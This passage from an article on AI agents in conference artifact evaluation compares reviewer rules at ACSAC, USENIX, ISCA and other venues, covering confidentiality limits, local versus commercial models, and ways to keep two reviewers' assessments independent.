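A future study could plant errors in some of the agent's reports and count how many of those errors reviewers catch. In a real evaluation, reviewers could record a provisional badge before they open the agent's report. This would take more time, but it would show the chairs how often the report changed a reviewer's mind.

### What conferences allow

In its section on coding agents, ACSAC's 2026 reviewer guide allows reviewers to use AI to solve setup problems, fix minor errors, interpret scripts and reproduce results, but "only as assistance, not as a substitute for reviewer judgment". Reviewers must verify any conclusion drawn from an AI tool's output before relying on it, and be able to defend every statement in their review. They remain responsible for the review's accuracy, fairness and completeness. They must also ensure that their tools don't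 disclose confidential material, such as unpublished bugs in widely used software.

The 2026 calls for OOPSLA, PoPETs, USENIX Security and ACM CAIS contain no rule on whether artifact reviewers may use AI, but some of their confidentiality rules limit its use. USENIX tells reviewers to keep no part of an artifact after the evaluation, and ACM CAIS forbids reviewers to share artifacts or related information outside the committee. Sending an unpublished artifact to a company's language model could break either rule, particularly if the company stores what it receives.

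Rules for reviewing papers are sometimes much stricter. The *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools* of ISCA, a computer architecture conference, forbid reviewers to use generative AI in any way. They cite confidentiality, including how hard it is to ensure that AI tools delete their copies of a paper. SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools* quote an ACM policy against uploading confidential submissions. These rules address papers, and a committee would need to decide how far they extend to artifacts, many of which are already public when the evaluation starts.

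A committee can avoid the problem with confidential artifacts by running an open-weight model on its own hardware. Heye and colleagues did this for their text screen, but used a commercial model for their setup agent because the small local one produced too many invalid commands. They also found local models much slower, even on powerful hardware. Amougou Mbida and Angermeir used commercial models throughout, and told the people testing their prototype not to upload anything confidential or unpublished.

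Committees that allow agents also need to keep their reviews independent. ACSAC assigns at least two reviewers to each artifact and has them run it separately, so that one can catch what the other misses. If both hand the work to the same model, they may miss many of the same problems. Chairs could ask reviewers to name the model and scaffold they used, and have at least one reviewer run each artifact without an agent or with a different one.
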